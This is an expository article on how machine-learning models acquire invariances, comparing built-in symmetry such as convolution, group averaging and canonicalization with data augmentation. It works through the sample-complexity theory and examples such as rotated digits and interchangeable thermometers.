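# Learning Invariances from Data or Specifying Them by Hand: Built-in Symmetry, Data Augmentation and Their Limits

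## What an invariance is, and five ways a model can come to have one

In machine learning, a model is invariant to a change in its input when the change does not affect its output. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits should still output 7 when the 7 in a picture moves three pixels to the left. Invariance matters mostly because it saves data. Without invariance to such shifts, a model may need examples of a 7 everywhere one can appear in the picture, instead of in just one place.

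Designers have long had two ways of giving a model this property. One is to build it into the structure of the network. The best-known example is the convolutional neural network, which applies the same small set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at every place in an image. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, trace that idea back to the neocognitron, a network that Fukushima described in 1980. The other way is data augmentation, in which the designer adds altered copies of the training examples, such as shifted or rotated pictures, to the training set. Chen and colleagues identify a forerunner in a program Baird wrote in 1992 to produce degraded versions of a given image. Researchers now disagree about how much the designer should specify. Some let an algorithm choose the alterations, and others have stopped specifying invariances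 at all because they think a large network with enough data will learn the ones it needs.

### Definitions, with handwritten digits

Let f be a model and x an image, such as a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset. Let g be a transformation, such as a quarter turn, and gx the transformed image. The model is invariant to g if f(gx) = f(x) for every image. It is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x), so that turning the image turns the output in the same way.

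Equivariance is easiest to understand in a model that outputs more than a class label. Bao and Song (2019), in *Equivariant neural networks and equivarification*, built a digit reader that returns both the digit and its angle (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). If the output for an image is (7, 0), the output for the same image after a quarter turn must be (7, 90). They rotated each test image by a random multiple of 90 degrees and counted an answer as correct only if both the digit and the angle were right. The network scored 96.8%, although the angle of a 0, a 1 or an 8 is often ambiguous. Dropping the angle from the output leaves an invariant classifier. Invariance is thus the special case of equivariance in which the transformation leaves the output unchanged, as Cohen and Welling (2016) point out in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*.

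Designers want equivariance inside a network even when they want the final output to be invariant, because a layer with invariant features loses information about how the parts of an object are arranged. A 6 and a 9, for example, each consist of a loop and a tail. If an early layer recorded only that a loop and a tail were present somewhere, later layers could not tell the two digits apart.

A symmetry group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo without leaving the set. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of size |G| = 4. Shifts by whole pixels form a group on an endless grid, but in a 28 by 28 picture a large enough shift pushes the ink off the edge and can't be undone. The orbit of a picture is the set of pictures the group can turn it into, so a 7 has an orbit of four pictures under these rotations. An invariant model gives the same answer for every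 picture in an orbit.

### Where a harmless turn stops being harmless

A 6 rotated by ten degrees is still a 6, but most readers will call it a 9 when it is rotated by 180 degrees. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, describe the label as rotationally invariant "up until it becomes a '9'". In *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs*, Mahan, Kvinge and Doster (2021) trained a network on digits at every angle, except for 6s and 9s, which they kept within 45 degrees of upright. They then tested it on one image of a 6 at 32 angles around the circle. The network labelled the image a 6 within the training range and a little beyond, and a 9 past 90 degrees.

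This everyday idea of "harmless up to a point" fits badly with the definitions above. If a model's output never changed when any picture was turned by 30 degrees, you could turn a 6 by 30 degrees six times, leaving it upside down, and the output would still be the same. Smaller turns would lead to the same result in more steps. Rotations of up to 45 degrees are not a group, since two turns of 30 degrees make one of 60, so an exact invariance to them cannot stop at 45. Romero and Lohit (2021) designed networks for this situation in *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data*, and they accept that equivariance to part of a group is only approximate unless that part is itself a group. A digit reader that tolerates slant and still separates 6 from 9 therefore needs an approximate invariance, or one that applies only to some pictures.

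### Two assumptions that people run together

An upside-down 4 raises a different difficulty. It is still a 4, and no other digit looks like it. But hardly anyone writes a 4 that way, so a digit reader will almost never receive one.

An appeal to symmetry may therefore rest on either of two assumptions. The label assumption is that the correct answer respects the transformation. The frequency assumption is that the transformed input is about as likely to occur as the original, or p(gx) ≈ p(x). *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) observes that work on equivariance states the label assumption openly but usually leaves the frequency assumption implicit. In the paper's examples, a baseball may appear in a photograph at any angle, while a coffee mug usually appears with its handle at the side. Rotating either object doesn't change its label, so the label assumption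 holds for both, but the frequency assumption fails for the mug. The paper calls this failure distributional symmetry breaking and reports a good deal of it in widely used benchmark data.

The two assumptions are easy to confuse because theorists often write them as a single equation. In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) assume that P(gX, Y) = P(X, Y) for every transformation g in a group, where X is a picture and Y its label. This joint probability is the product of how often the picture occurs and how likely the label is given the picture, and under the equation neither factor changes. A theorem that starts from it therefore guarantees nothing for data in which only the labels are invariant. Cohen and Welling state both assumptions explicitly when they justify convolution, saying that the labels and the distribution of the data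 are both approximately unaffected by shifts. That is reasonable for shifts, since a cat can sit almost anywhere in a photograph, but much less so for rotations of a cat or of a 4.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) turns the distinction into definitions and illustrates them with a half turn. An invariant model is correct for the digit 0, because the turned picture occurs in the data with the same label. It is incorrect for a 6, because the turned picture occurs with a different label. For a 4 the symmetry is extrinsic, meaning that the transformed picture never occurs in the data.

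The standard example of a broken label, a 6 rotated until it looks like a 9, is contested. Lawrence and colleagues argue that the two are distinct digits that merely look alike, and they cite evidence that a classifier can still separate them with high accuracy. On that reading the label assumption holds, and rotation only discards a useful clue, namely which way up the digit was. This seems defensible for handwriting but less so for house numbers, where, according to *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020), a rotated six and a rotated nine usually cannot be told apart. Some of its experiments leave both digits out for this reason. If two identical pictures need different labels, no invariant model can get both right, however large it is. If they differ in some small feature of the pen stroke, an invariant model can succeed in principle, though the task has become harder.

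### Why every learner needs an assumption

A learner cannot generalise from examples without assuming something beyond them. Mitchell's *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) makes this point, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves it by counting. Take n possible inputs, each with one of k labels, and a learner that has seen the labels of m of them. Exactly k^(n−m) complete labellings agree with those examples. For any remaining input, each possible label is assigned by exactly k^(n−m−1) of these labellings, so the examples alone favour no answer.

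Suppose a learner has four pictures, a 7 in each of its quarter-turn positions, and ten possible labels for each. If it knows only the label of the upright picture, a thousand labellings of the other three remain possible, including a hundred in which the upside-down 7 is labelled a 3. Assuming that quarter turns do not change the digit leaves only one. An invariance helps only by ruling out labellings in this way, and it does harm when it rules out the correct one. With a 6 instead of a 7, the same assumption again leaves one labelling, but in it the upside-down picture is labelled a 6 when readers would call it a 9.

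Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies when a learner tries to pick up the right assumption from earlier problems. If each earlier problem counts as a single example, the problems already solved are equally consistent with every possible next one, so the learner must start with some preference.

This result is weaker than it sounds. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) stresses that such theorems depend on very strong assumptions about the lack of structure in the labels, for instance that all labellings are equally probable. It adds that a general preference for simple labellings is enough to learn on data whose labels are simple. Ebtekar and colleagues also recommend a general preference of this kind, for short programs that can draw on whatever information is already available. The counting argument therefore proves that a learner needs some assumption,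 but leaves open whether anyone has to specify rotation by hand. One rule that covers a 7 in every position is shorter than four separate rules, so a learner that favours short rules might arrive at the invariance on its own.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes two forms the assumption can take, hard restrictions and soft preferences. A convolutional network is a hard restriction because it cannot learn to treat the left and right of a picture by different rules. The soft version starts with an unrestricted network and adds a penalty that grows as its weights depart from the convolutional pattern. Training can then break the symmetry if doing so improves the fit to the data enough to outweigh the penalty. Wilson generally favors soft preferences, partly because real data may be only approximately symmetric.

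### Five positions on one line

The positions in the dispute are ordered by how much the designer has to know in advance, from most to least.

1. Build the symmetry into the architecture. The designer must know the exact group, must be confident that the correct answers respect all of it, and must be able to construct layers that enforce it, as Cohen and Welling did for shifts, quarter turns and reflections.
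2. Augment by hand. The designer must know which altered copies of an example keep their label, and how far the alteration can go before they lose it, but the alterations need not form a group.
3. Search over a menu of augmentations. The designer must draw up a list of plausible alterations and set aside labelled data on which to score them. AutoAugment, the program that established the approach, uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) to find the best combination.
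4. Infer the invariance with a purpose-built procedure. The designer must name a family of transformations, such as rotations up to some unknown angle, and the procedure settles the extent; Augerino, the method of Benton and colleagues, does so during training and from the training data alone.
5. Leave it to ordinary training. The designer need know nothing about the symmetry, and relies on the data being plentiful and varied enough to show it.

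*Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) distinguishes search methods from inference methods by what they require. The leading search methods need held-out data and solve two nested optimization problems, one for the augmentations and one for the network, while inference methods work on the training set.

Only building an invariance into the architecture guarantees that it holds whatever the weights turn out to be. Bao and Song did not rotate their training images, since doing so would have made no difference to the result in their network. Lyle and colleagues emphasize that training on rotated copies gives no such guarantee, because it minimizes the average error over the copies without requiring the outputs to agree.

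In practice people mix the positions. Chen and colleagues, for instance, made a convolutional network more accurate by adding flipped and cropped copies of its training images. Wilson's soft preference lies between building a symmetry in and leaving the model alone. So does one of the methods in Otto (2023), *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning*, which starts from a set of candidate symmetries and lets the model break one when the data give sufficient evidence against it. Scientific applications are currently moving away from built-in symmetry. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules and replaced the built-in equivariance of AlphaFold 2 with augmentation. The best-known slogan for building in nothing is the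 computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, that building in human ideas about thinking does not work in the long run. Even so, one of Sutton's own examples of success, as Ebtekar and colleagues quote it, was a kind of network that kept convolution and some invariances.

### What "learned from data" can mean

Santos-Escriche and colleagues write that transformers, a general-purpose type of network, "learn" symmetries. In their experiments, the researchers chose a symmetry, such as rotation, trained on a fixed number of rotated copies of each shape, and measured how steady the outputs became. "Learned" is a fair word because the invariance is in the weights and the architecture does not guarantee it, but the knowledge that rotation does not matter came from the researchers.

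Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, use the phrase differently, for invariance that a network learns from the way objects happen to vary in ordinary photographs, without being told which changes to ignore. They compared image classifiers before and after training on such photographs, with and without the standard augmentations, and concluded that the photographs were the main source of invariance and that augmentation added only a little. Training reduced invariance to rotation, however.

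A network that becomes rotation-invariant by training on rotated copies made by its designer has shown that it can learn a symmetry somebody already knew, which is not evidence that it can discover an unknown one. Discovery also depends on whether the data contain enough natural variation to reveal the symmetry. Some well-known results fall between the two. Augerino recovers full rotation invariance from rotated MNIST without being told the range of angles, but the digits in that dataset lie at all angles because its makers rotated them. Bouchacourt and colleagues object more generally that researchers had mostly tested symmetry-discovery methods on synthetic or artificially augmented data, and that such methods can hurt performance when transferred to real images.

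## The case for building the symmetry into the model

A model's designer often knows a symmetry before seeing any data. The energy of an isolated molecule does not change when a chemist rotates the coordinate axes, and a set of ten measurements is the same set in any order. People who build symmetries into their models argue that, in cases like these, a model should not have to learn what its designer already knows for certain. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, give the usual reason, which is that a more flexible model needs extra examples to learn to ignore the transformation.

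King, Mixon and colleagues (2026), in *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks*, describe two advantages of symmetric networks besides this saving in data. Because such a network shares its weights, it can carry more information through its hidden layers for the same number of trainable parameters. It is also robust to every transformation in the group, including those absent from the training data.

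### Sharing weights

Convolution is the oldest way of building in a symmetry. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, explain it with a one-dimensional "image", a row of d pixels whose ends join up so that shifts form a group. An ordinary two-layer network compares the row with N templates, each a list of d weights. It multiplies each pixel by the matching weight, adds up the products, passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ, and combines the N results with coefficients a:

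f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩)

The convolutional version compares each template with the row in all d shifted positions and averages the results. Writing g_ℓ for a shift by ℓ pixels, this gives

f(x) = (1/d) Σᵢ aᵢ Σ_ℓ σ(⟨wᵢ, g_ℓ x⟩)

The two networks have the same number of weights. Shifting the input of the second network reorders the terms in the inner sum but doesn't change their total, so the output is invariant whatever the weights are. Practical convolutional networks also use templates much shorter than the image, a feature that Mei and colleagues leave out of their analysis.

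Group convolution extends the idea to other transformations. King and colleagues illustrate it with the twelve rotations by multiples of 30 degrees. The first layer compares the image with a template at every position and in each of the twelve orientations, producing a stack of sheets, one per orientation. If the input turns by 30 degrees, each sheet turns with it and moves one place along the stack, so the layer is equivariant. Later layers use templates that extend across the stack as well as the image, and they also share weights over the twelve orientations. At the end, the network takes the largest value across the sheets at each point and then pools over positions. A maximum does not depend on the order of the values, so the result is invariant. A network that learns rotation from rotated copies has to learn edge detectors for many orientations, whereas this one can learn a single detector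 and reuse it in all twelve.

On a grid of pixels, the construction is exact only for quarter turns. A 30-degree turn moves most pixels to positions between grid points, so the program has to interpolate.

### Invariant inputs, averaging and standard poses

A designer can also leave the network as it is and feed it only quantities that the symmetry doesn't change. Elesedy and Zaidi give the simplest case, a point in the plane under rotation about the origin. Any rotation-invariant function of the point depends only on its distance from the origin. A model that receives this distance instead of the two coordinates is automatically invariant and loses no information that an invariant function could use. For a molecule, the natural quantities are the distances between pairs of atoms, which stay the same when the molecule is shifted or rotated. Reflection doesn't change them either, so a model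 that receives only distances cannot distinguish a left-handed molecule from its right-handed mirror image. If handedness matters, the designer has to add a quantity that differs between the two.

Group averaging works with any model. It runs the model on every version of the input and averages the outputs:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(gx)

A digit reader can be made invariant to quarter turns by running it on all four rotations of the image and averaging the scores. The average is exactly invariant because, as in convolution, transforming the input only reorders the sum. As Elesedy and Zaidi describe, any function splits into a symmetric part and a part that averages to zero over each orbit. The horizontal coordinate of a point, for example, averages to zero over all rotations. Averaging keeps the symmetric part and removes the other. When the data distribution is symmetric, the result is the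 invariant function closest to the original.

Canonicalization moves each input to one standard member of its orbit before the model sees it, so the model runs once per input instead of |G| times. *When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) gives easy examples, which are taking the absolute value of a number if its sign is irrelevant, sorting a list if its order is irrelevant, and subtracting the centre of a point cloud if its position is irrelevant.

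A small change in the input can cause a large change in the standard pose. Suppose a digit reader turns each picture until the quadrant with the most ink is at the top left. If two quadrants hold nearly the same amount, one extra speck can change the pose by a quarter turn, so two almost identical pictures reach the model in different positions. Sverdlov and colleagues prove that the error bounds for canonicalized models lie between those for averaged models and those for models with no symmetry. A rule with such sudden changes can do as badly as having no symmetry, but the three easy examples achieve the better bound because they never move two inputs further apart.

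No continuous canonicalization rule exists for unordered sets of points with two or more coordinates, so the designer has to choose a discontinuous one. Sorting the points by their first coordinate makes the quantity that controls the bound grow exponentially with the number of points. Ordering them along a Hilbert curve, a path on which neighbouring points are also close in space, makes it grow only polynomially. These are upper bounds and may be loose, as Sverdlov and colleagues acknowledge, although averaging also beat canonicalization in their experiments.

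### Why an orbit counts as one example

One label applies to every input in an orbit, as with the four positions of the 7, so an invariant model only has to learn about orbits, not individual inputs. Sverdlov and colleagues express this geometrically: covering the space of inputs with balls of a given radius takes at most |G| times as many balls as covering the space of orbits. This is the intuition behind the standard claim that a symmetry can cut the data a model needs by up to a factor of |G|. The reduction can be smaller because some orbits have fewer than |G| members, as when a perfectly round 0 looks the same after every turn.

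For a long time the benefit of building in symmetry was closer to a heuristic than a theorem. According to Elesedy and Zaidi, earlier results bounded only the worst case, so ordinary training might still find a symmetric solution on its own for many realistic problems. They proved a strict benefit. If the target is invariant and the data distribution is symmetric, averaging any predictor over the symmetry's transformations lowers its expected squared error by exactly the mean square of the part that averaging removes. They also showed that for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, the size of this gain depends on how many independent linear functions the symmetry rules out. Invariance to reflecting one coordinate rules out one, and invariance to permuting all d coordinates rules out d − 1, leaving only the sum of the coordinates.

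Other results concern kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with the training examples and approximate the behaviour of some very wide neural networks. Mei and colleagues studied inputs spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere or hypercube. They found that building shift invariance into a model for images of d pixels reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of about d (784 for an MNIST digit). They warn that the size of the symmetry group, |G|, does not always predict the gain. A signal made of d frequency components can shift by any fraction of a pixel, so its group is infinite, but the gain is still only d. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021) studied kernels on the sphere in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*. They found that the gain can approach |G| as the number of samples grows, and that no method can do better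 under their assumptions.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, extended the theory to continuous groups and to a wide class of curved spaces. Up to constants, the error in their theorem falls as

(σ² · vol / n)^(s/(s + d/2))

where n is the number of samples, σ² the noise variance, s the smoothness of the target, and vol and d the volume and dimension of the space of orbits. They also proved that no estimator can improve on this rate. A finite group divides the volume by |G|, which has the same effect as multiplying the number of samples by |G|. For sets of m items that factor is m!, or 3.6 million when m is 10.

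A continuous group can help more, because it lowers the dimension d. Three points in space have nine coordinates. Shifts and rotations account for six, leaving three, which can be taken as the side lengths of the triangle. With a smoothness of s = 6, the exponent rises from 0.57 to 0.80. Cutting the error tenfold then takes about 18 times as much data, instead of 56 times without the symmetry.

All of these theorems need the label assumption to hold exactly, and they generally need the frequency assumption too. Elesedy and Zaidi use the frequency assumption in their main lemma, and for Mei and colleagues it follows from uniform inputs. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also assume uniform sampling, though they state that their results hold for non-uniform data as well. The frequency assumption matters because the |G| − 1 extra examples help only if the model will be used on inputs like them. Lawrence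 and colleagues show that enforcing a true symmetry can increase the error when this assumption fails.

Direct measurements of the predicted factor of |G| are rare. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, attempted one with points in a ring, labelled in a pattern of n identical petals for n between 1 and 12. Adly counted how many training points a small network needed to reach 80% accuracy, with and without the rotation symmetry built in. Theory predicts that doubling the size of the group doubles the symmetric network's relative advantage, which corresponds to a rate of 1. The estimate was 1.28, but the more cautious of two confidence intervals ran from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repeat with more closely spaced sample sizes gave −0.82. Adly chose this way of estimating the rate after a first look at the data, and calls the study exploratory. The results are too noisy to confirm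 or refute the predicted factor.

### Fifty thermometers

For linear regression, we can compute the gain exactly. Suppose a building has ten rooms with five interchangeable thermometers in each, and its manager wants to predict the heating bill as a linear function of the fifty readings. Swapping two thermometers in the same room must not change the prediction, so their weights must be equal and the prediction depends only on the ten room totals. The d = 50 features therefore reduce to d0 = 10 invariant ones.

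The manager fits the weights by least squares to n days of data, with noise of variance σ² in the bills. With or without the symmetry, the model can represent the true function, so all of its error comes from fitting noise. This error grows with the number of weights and shrinks with the number of days. Lawrence and colleagues give the exact risk, meaning the average squared gap between the prediction and the noise-free answer, for Gaussian inputs and n > d + 1. It is σ²d/(n − d − 1) without the symmetry and σ²d0/(n − d0 − 1) with it. For 100 days and σ² = 1, these are 50/49 ≈ 1.02 and 10/89 ≈ 0.11.

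The manager could also fit all fifty weights and then average them within each room. If the data are symmetric, the risk of this approach is σ²d0/(n − d − 1).

| Days of data | No symmetry | Averaged after fitting | Built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.56 | 1.11 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.0105 | 0.0101 |

With 100 days of data, the built-in symmetry reduces the risk by a factor of nine. To do as well without it, the manager would need 496 days, about five times as many. With 1,000 days all three risks are small, and it hardly matters whether the averaging comes during the fit or after it. The timing matters a good deal when data are scarce, because noise has already distorted the fifty weights somewhat before they are averaged. Mei and colleagues found a starker contrast in kernel regression. Averaging the outputs of an ordinary kernel method did not significantly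 improve it, but training the same method on all the transformed copies of the data was mathematically equivalent to building the symmetry into the kernel.

The example also shows that |G| is an upper bound on the saving in data, not an estimate of it. The group of all swaps within rooms has 120¹⁰ members, about 6 × 10²⁰, yet the saving is only about fivefold. Moving the thermometers round by one place in every room at once generates a group of five members, which leaves the same ten totals invariant and so saves just as much. In a linear model, the saving depends only on how many free weights the symmetry leaves.

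### What the approach costs

Building a symmetry into a model requires knowing the exact group in advance, which excludes many tasks that only look symmetric. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, mention medical images, where left and right mirror each other only roughly. Supporters of built-in symmetry accept this limit, since their argument is about symmetries known for certain.

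Building in the symmetry may also leave a network unable to represent the function the task needs, even when that function has the symmetry. This depends on the architecture. King and colleagues cite proofs that several classes of invariant and equivariant networks can approximate any function with the right symmetry, but they also cite limitations that other researchers have found in shallow equivariant networks.

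Symmetric layers also take more computation. A layer that compares templates in twelve orientations does roughly twelve times the work of one that uses a single orientation. Adly's symmetric network runs once for every member of the group, and even where it needed fewer examples, it took roughly the same total computation to reach the target accuracy. The designer saves only data, which helps most where labels are expensive, as in much of science.

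Exact averaging needs the most computation of all when the group is large. Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning with Exact Invariances in Polynomial Time* that averaging a kernel over a group takes time proportional to at least n²|G|, where n is the number of training examples and |G| is the size of the group, because every pair of examples requires a sum over the whole group. A list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. For a continuous group such as all rotations, the sum has infinitely many terms.

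One response is to average over a few randomly chosen transformations. Tahmasebi and Weber proved that, when averaging a black-box model with fixed weights, exact symmetry requires a number of terms proportional to |G|, while approximate symmetry requires only about log |G|. In their illustration with a group of 100 rotations, an average over five random ones already looks nearly symmetric, but exact symmetry takes all 100. They see this as a reason to prefer approximate symmetry in practice. However, an approximately invariant model may still assign slightly different energies to the same molecule in two orientations, which is a drawback for anyone who wants guaranteed symmetry.

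### Exact invariance without summing over the group

Soleymani and colleagues showed in 2025 that, for regression with finite groups, exact invariance does not require the full sum over the group. Their method uses generators, a few members of the group that can be combined to produce all the others. A function that is invariant to the generators is invariant to the whole group, and a finite group never needs more than log₂|G| of them, which is at most 61 for the orderings of 20 items. Infinite groups may have no finite set of generators, so the method does not extend to them.

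The same four researchers removed this limitation in September 2026. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that returns an exactly invariant regression function for any known compact group, such as a finite group or the rotations. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of samples and the dimension of the data, and does not depend on the size of the group.

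The algorithm starts by choosing r basis functions, such as waves of increasing frequency, and estimating the target's coefficient on each one from the data. For smooth targets, r is at most about the square root of the number of samples, so 10,000 samples require no more than about 100 basis functions. Each member g of the group acts on the r coefficients as a matrix D(g), and a function with coefficients f is invariant to g exactly when it satisfies the linear equations D(g)f = f. The algorithm draws random members of the group and keeps one only if its equations rule out functions that the earlier ones allowed. Each member it keeps removes at least one dimension from the space of permitted functions, so it keeps at most r. With high probability, after on the order of r² draws, the remaining space contains exactly the functions that are invariant to the whole group. The algorithm then replaces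 the estimated coefficients with the nearest ones in that space.

Functions on a circle show why so few members are enough. Rotating the circle by a random angle leaves a constant function unchanged but changes every wave that completes one or more full cycles around the circle. A wave with three cycles would stay the same if the angle were exactly 120 degrees, but the probability of drawing such an angle is zero. One random rotation is therefore enough to identify the functions that are invariant to all of the infinitely many rotations.

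This result is compatible with Tahmasebi and Weber's proof that exact averaging needs a number of terms proportional to |G|. Their proof applies to methods that can only average the outputs of a black-box model. The new algorithm works directly on coefficients, where the effect of each transformation can be written explicitly, and never averages over the group.

The guarantee's main restriction is that it covers regression in a chosen space of functions and does not extend to training a deep network. Soleymani and colleagues also assume that the inputs are spread evenly over their domain, or at least have bounded density, and that a program can draw random members of the group. Their companion result for unknown groups needs stronger assumptions.

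How much data the algorithm saves depends on the space of functions. If the space has a fixed, finite dimension, the error is proportional to the number of independent invariant functions divided by n, which is the best possible rate and the one the thermometer example suggests. For the broader class of smooth functions that Tahmasebi and Jegelka studied, the algorithm's output is still exactly invariant, but its guaranteed rate is only the one regression achieves without symmetry. The proof does not establish the factor of |G|. The known way to obtain that factor still involves averaging over the entire group, and it is an open question whether any polynomial-time method can achieve it.

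## The case for hand-specified data augmentation

Data augmentation avoids the computation needed to average a model over a group at every prediction. The network instead trains on altered copies of the data, then runs only once per prediction.

Data augmentation is older than deep learning. In the 1990s researchers called the altered copies of training examples virtual examples. In 1992 Tomaso Poggio and Thomas Vetter suggested that a program with one view of a symmetrical object, such as a face, could generate more views and learn from those too. At about the same time Patrice Simard, Yann LeCun and two colleagues published tangent propagation, a related method that needs no copies. It computes the direction in which a small rotation moves each picture, and penalizes the network according to how fast its output changes in that direction. Altered copies proved more popular, and by 2012 they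 were part of AlexNet, the network whose success led most computer-vision researchers to adopt deep learning.

### What augmented training minimizes

Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimize the average loss over n training examples, where the loss L measures how far the network's output for an input x is from the label y. Augmented training minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ E_g L(f(gxᵢ), yᵢ)

where E_g is the average over transformations g drawn from a distribution that the designer chooses. For quarter turns, this is the plain average of four losses, one for each position of the digit.

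In practice, training programs rarely compute the average over all transformations. Each time a program picks an example, it applies one randomly drawn transformation and uses the altered copy to adjust the weights. Chen and colleagues show that this amounts to gradient descent on the averaged loss, because the gradient from a random copy is correct on average. The method therefore works even for infinite sets of transformations, such as all rotations.

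Augmentation averages losses, whereas group averaging averages outputs. With squared error, a line of algebra connects the two:

average loss over the copies = loss of the averaged output + variance of the outputs across the copies

Suppose the right answer is 1 and the network's outputs for the four positions are 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. Their average is exactly 1, so a group-averaged model has no error. The augmented loss is 0.05, all of it from differences between the four outputs, so training continues to push them together. Augmentation therefore implicitly penalizes lack of invariance. For small random rotations and a network that already fits its examples well, this penalty is approximately the one in tangent propagation, with a weight equal to the variance of the angles.

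### Why the average helps

Chen and colleagues explain the benefit as a reduction in variance. A training set is a random sample, so the loss, the gradient and the fitted weights would all come out differently with another sample. If the label assumption and the frequency assumption both hold exactly, all four positions of a 7 are equally likely, and the position in which it happened to turn up is pure noise. Averaging over the orbit removes this noise and leaves the expected value unchanged. For any quantity f that the program computes from an example X, with f̄ as its average over the orbit,

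Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E[Var_g f(gX)]

The last term is the variation within orbits, which full augmentation removes.

For example, a half-trained network might have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on one handwritten digit in four positions, and 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 on another digit in the same positions. The loss on one randomly chosen picture has a variance of 0.09, of which 0.04 comes from the difference between the digits' average losses (0.4 and 0.8) and 0.05 from differences between positions. Averaging a digit's loss over all four positions leaves only the 0.04.

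Chen and colleagues apply the same decomposition to gradients and derive a smaller error in the fitted weights. The gain depends on how much the gradient varies along an orbit, and the copies add nothing if the gradient is the same in all four positions. In one simulation, they estimated a mean consisting of 100 numbers that read the same in both directions, a simplified model of the left-right symmetry of a face. Adding a reversed copy of each observation halved the mean squared error. For a simple two-layer network and data unaffected by circular shifts, they calculated an efficiency gain of about d/2 for inputs of length d. This is the same order as the factor of d that Mei and colleagues found for built-in shift invariance.

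Using only a few copies keeps part of the benefit. In the example of the two digits, averaging k randomly drawn copies reduces the variation between positions from 0.05 to 0.05/k, so two copies bring the total variance down to 0.065. The choice of copies also matters. Always pairing a picture with its half turn brings the total to 0.05, while pairing it with its quarter turn brings it only to 0.06, because here a half turn changes the loss more on average. Chen and colleagues likewise advise practitioners to choose transformations that make the gradient vary a lot. The number of copies a network needs to become invariant differs greatly between symmetries, as the section on ordinary training describes.

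### When augmentation and built-in symmetry agree

In linear regression, data augmentation and built-in symmetry can give exactly the same answer. Suppose the manager of the building with five interchangeable thermometers in each of ten rooms adds copies of each day's data, with the readings rearranged within rooms in every possible way. If a fit gave two thermometers in one room weights of 2 and 4, swapping those weights would fit the enlarged data equally well, because the enlarged data are unchanged when the two thermometers swap places. Squared error is convex, so weights of 3 and 3 would fit better still. The best fit must therefore have equal weights within each room. With such weights, every copy of a day leads to the same prediction as the original, so fitting the enlarged data gives the same weights as fitting the original data with the symmetry built in.

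The manager therefore gets the lower risk that built-in symmetry gives, not the higher risk of fitting first and averaging afterwards. Five copies of each day's readings are enough, one for each step in moving them round within the rooms.

The argument requires the average of two solutions to be a solution too, which isn't generally true for deep networks. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) studies one of the simplest models in which averaging fails, a network that multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with no nonlinear step between them. If a middle layer is narrow, the network can represent only matrices up to a certain rank, and the average of two such matrices may exceed that limit.

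They compared three ways of making the network's overall matrix W invariant. Full augmentation trains on every transformed copy. Hard-wiring allows only matrices that satisfy WG = 0, where G is the identity matrix minus the transformation, so that WGx is the change in output when x is transformed. The third method leaves W free but adds a penalty λ‖WG‖² to the loss. If the transformations preserve lengths, as quarter turns of an image do, augmentation and hard-wiring have the same best solution. The best solution with the penalty approaches that one continuously as λ grows, but generally reaches it only in the limit.

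Duan and Montúfar also compared the critical points, where the gradient is zero and training may slow down. In all three problems the best solution is the only minimum, and every other critical point is a saddle, from which the loss decreases in some direction. Augmentation and hard-wiring have the same critical points, all invariant. The penalty can add others. Let r be the largest rank the network allows, d the number of input dimensions that the symmetry leaves free, and m the smaller of the input and output sizes. If d is smaller than m, there are "d choose r" critical points with augmentation or hard-wiring and "m choose r" with the penalty. For d = 4, m = 10 and r = 2, the counts are 6 and 45.

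One experiment tested the theory on 1,000 MNIST digits, excluding 9s, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. Hard-wiring, augmentation and the penalty reached similar accuracy after about 500 passes through the data, provided that the penalty had a suitable weight. Augmentation needed no additional labelled digits, but it required more computation. It processed four times as many images as hard-wiring and used about four times as many weights, because the hard-wired network received 49 averaged pixel values instead of 196 raw ones. During augmented training, the part of W that broke the symmetry first grew and then shrank toward zero.

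Duan and Montúfar point out that the exact agreement usually fails when the model is more complicated or the loss is not squared error. In their experiments with two-layer nonlinear networks, augmentation and hard-wiring still ended with similar losses, but the invariance was harder for the more expressive models to learn from the data.

A designer who wants an exact guarantee of invariance from an ordinary architecture can average the network's outputs over the group, both in training and at prediction time, which takes |G| runs per prediction. Removing the averaging after training loses the guarantee, because training an averaged output doesn't push the separate outputs to agree, as the example with outputs from 0.7 to 1.3 shows.

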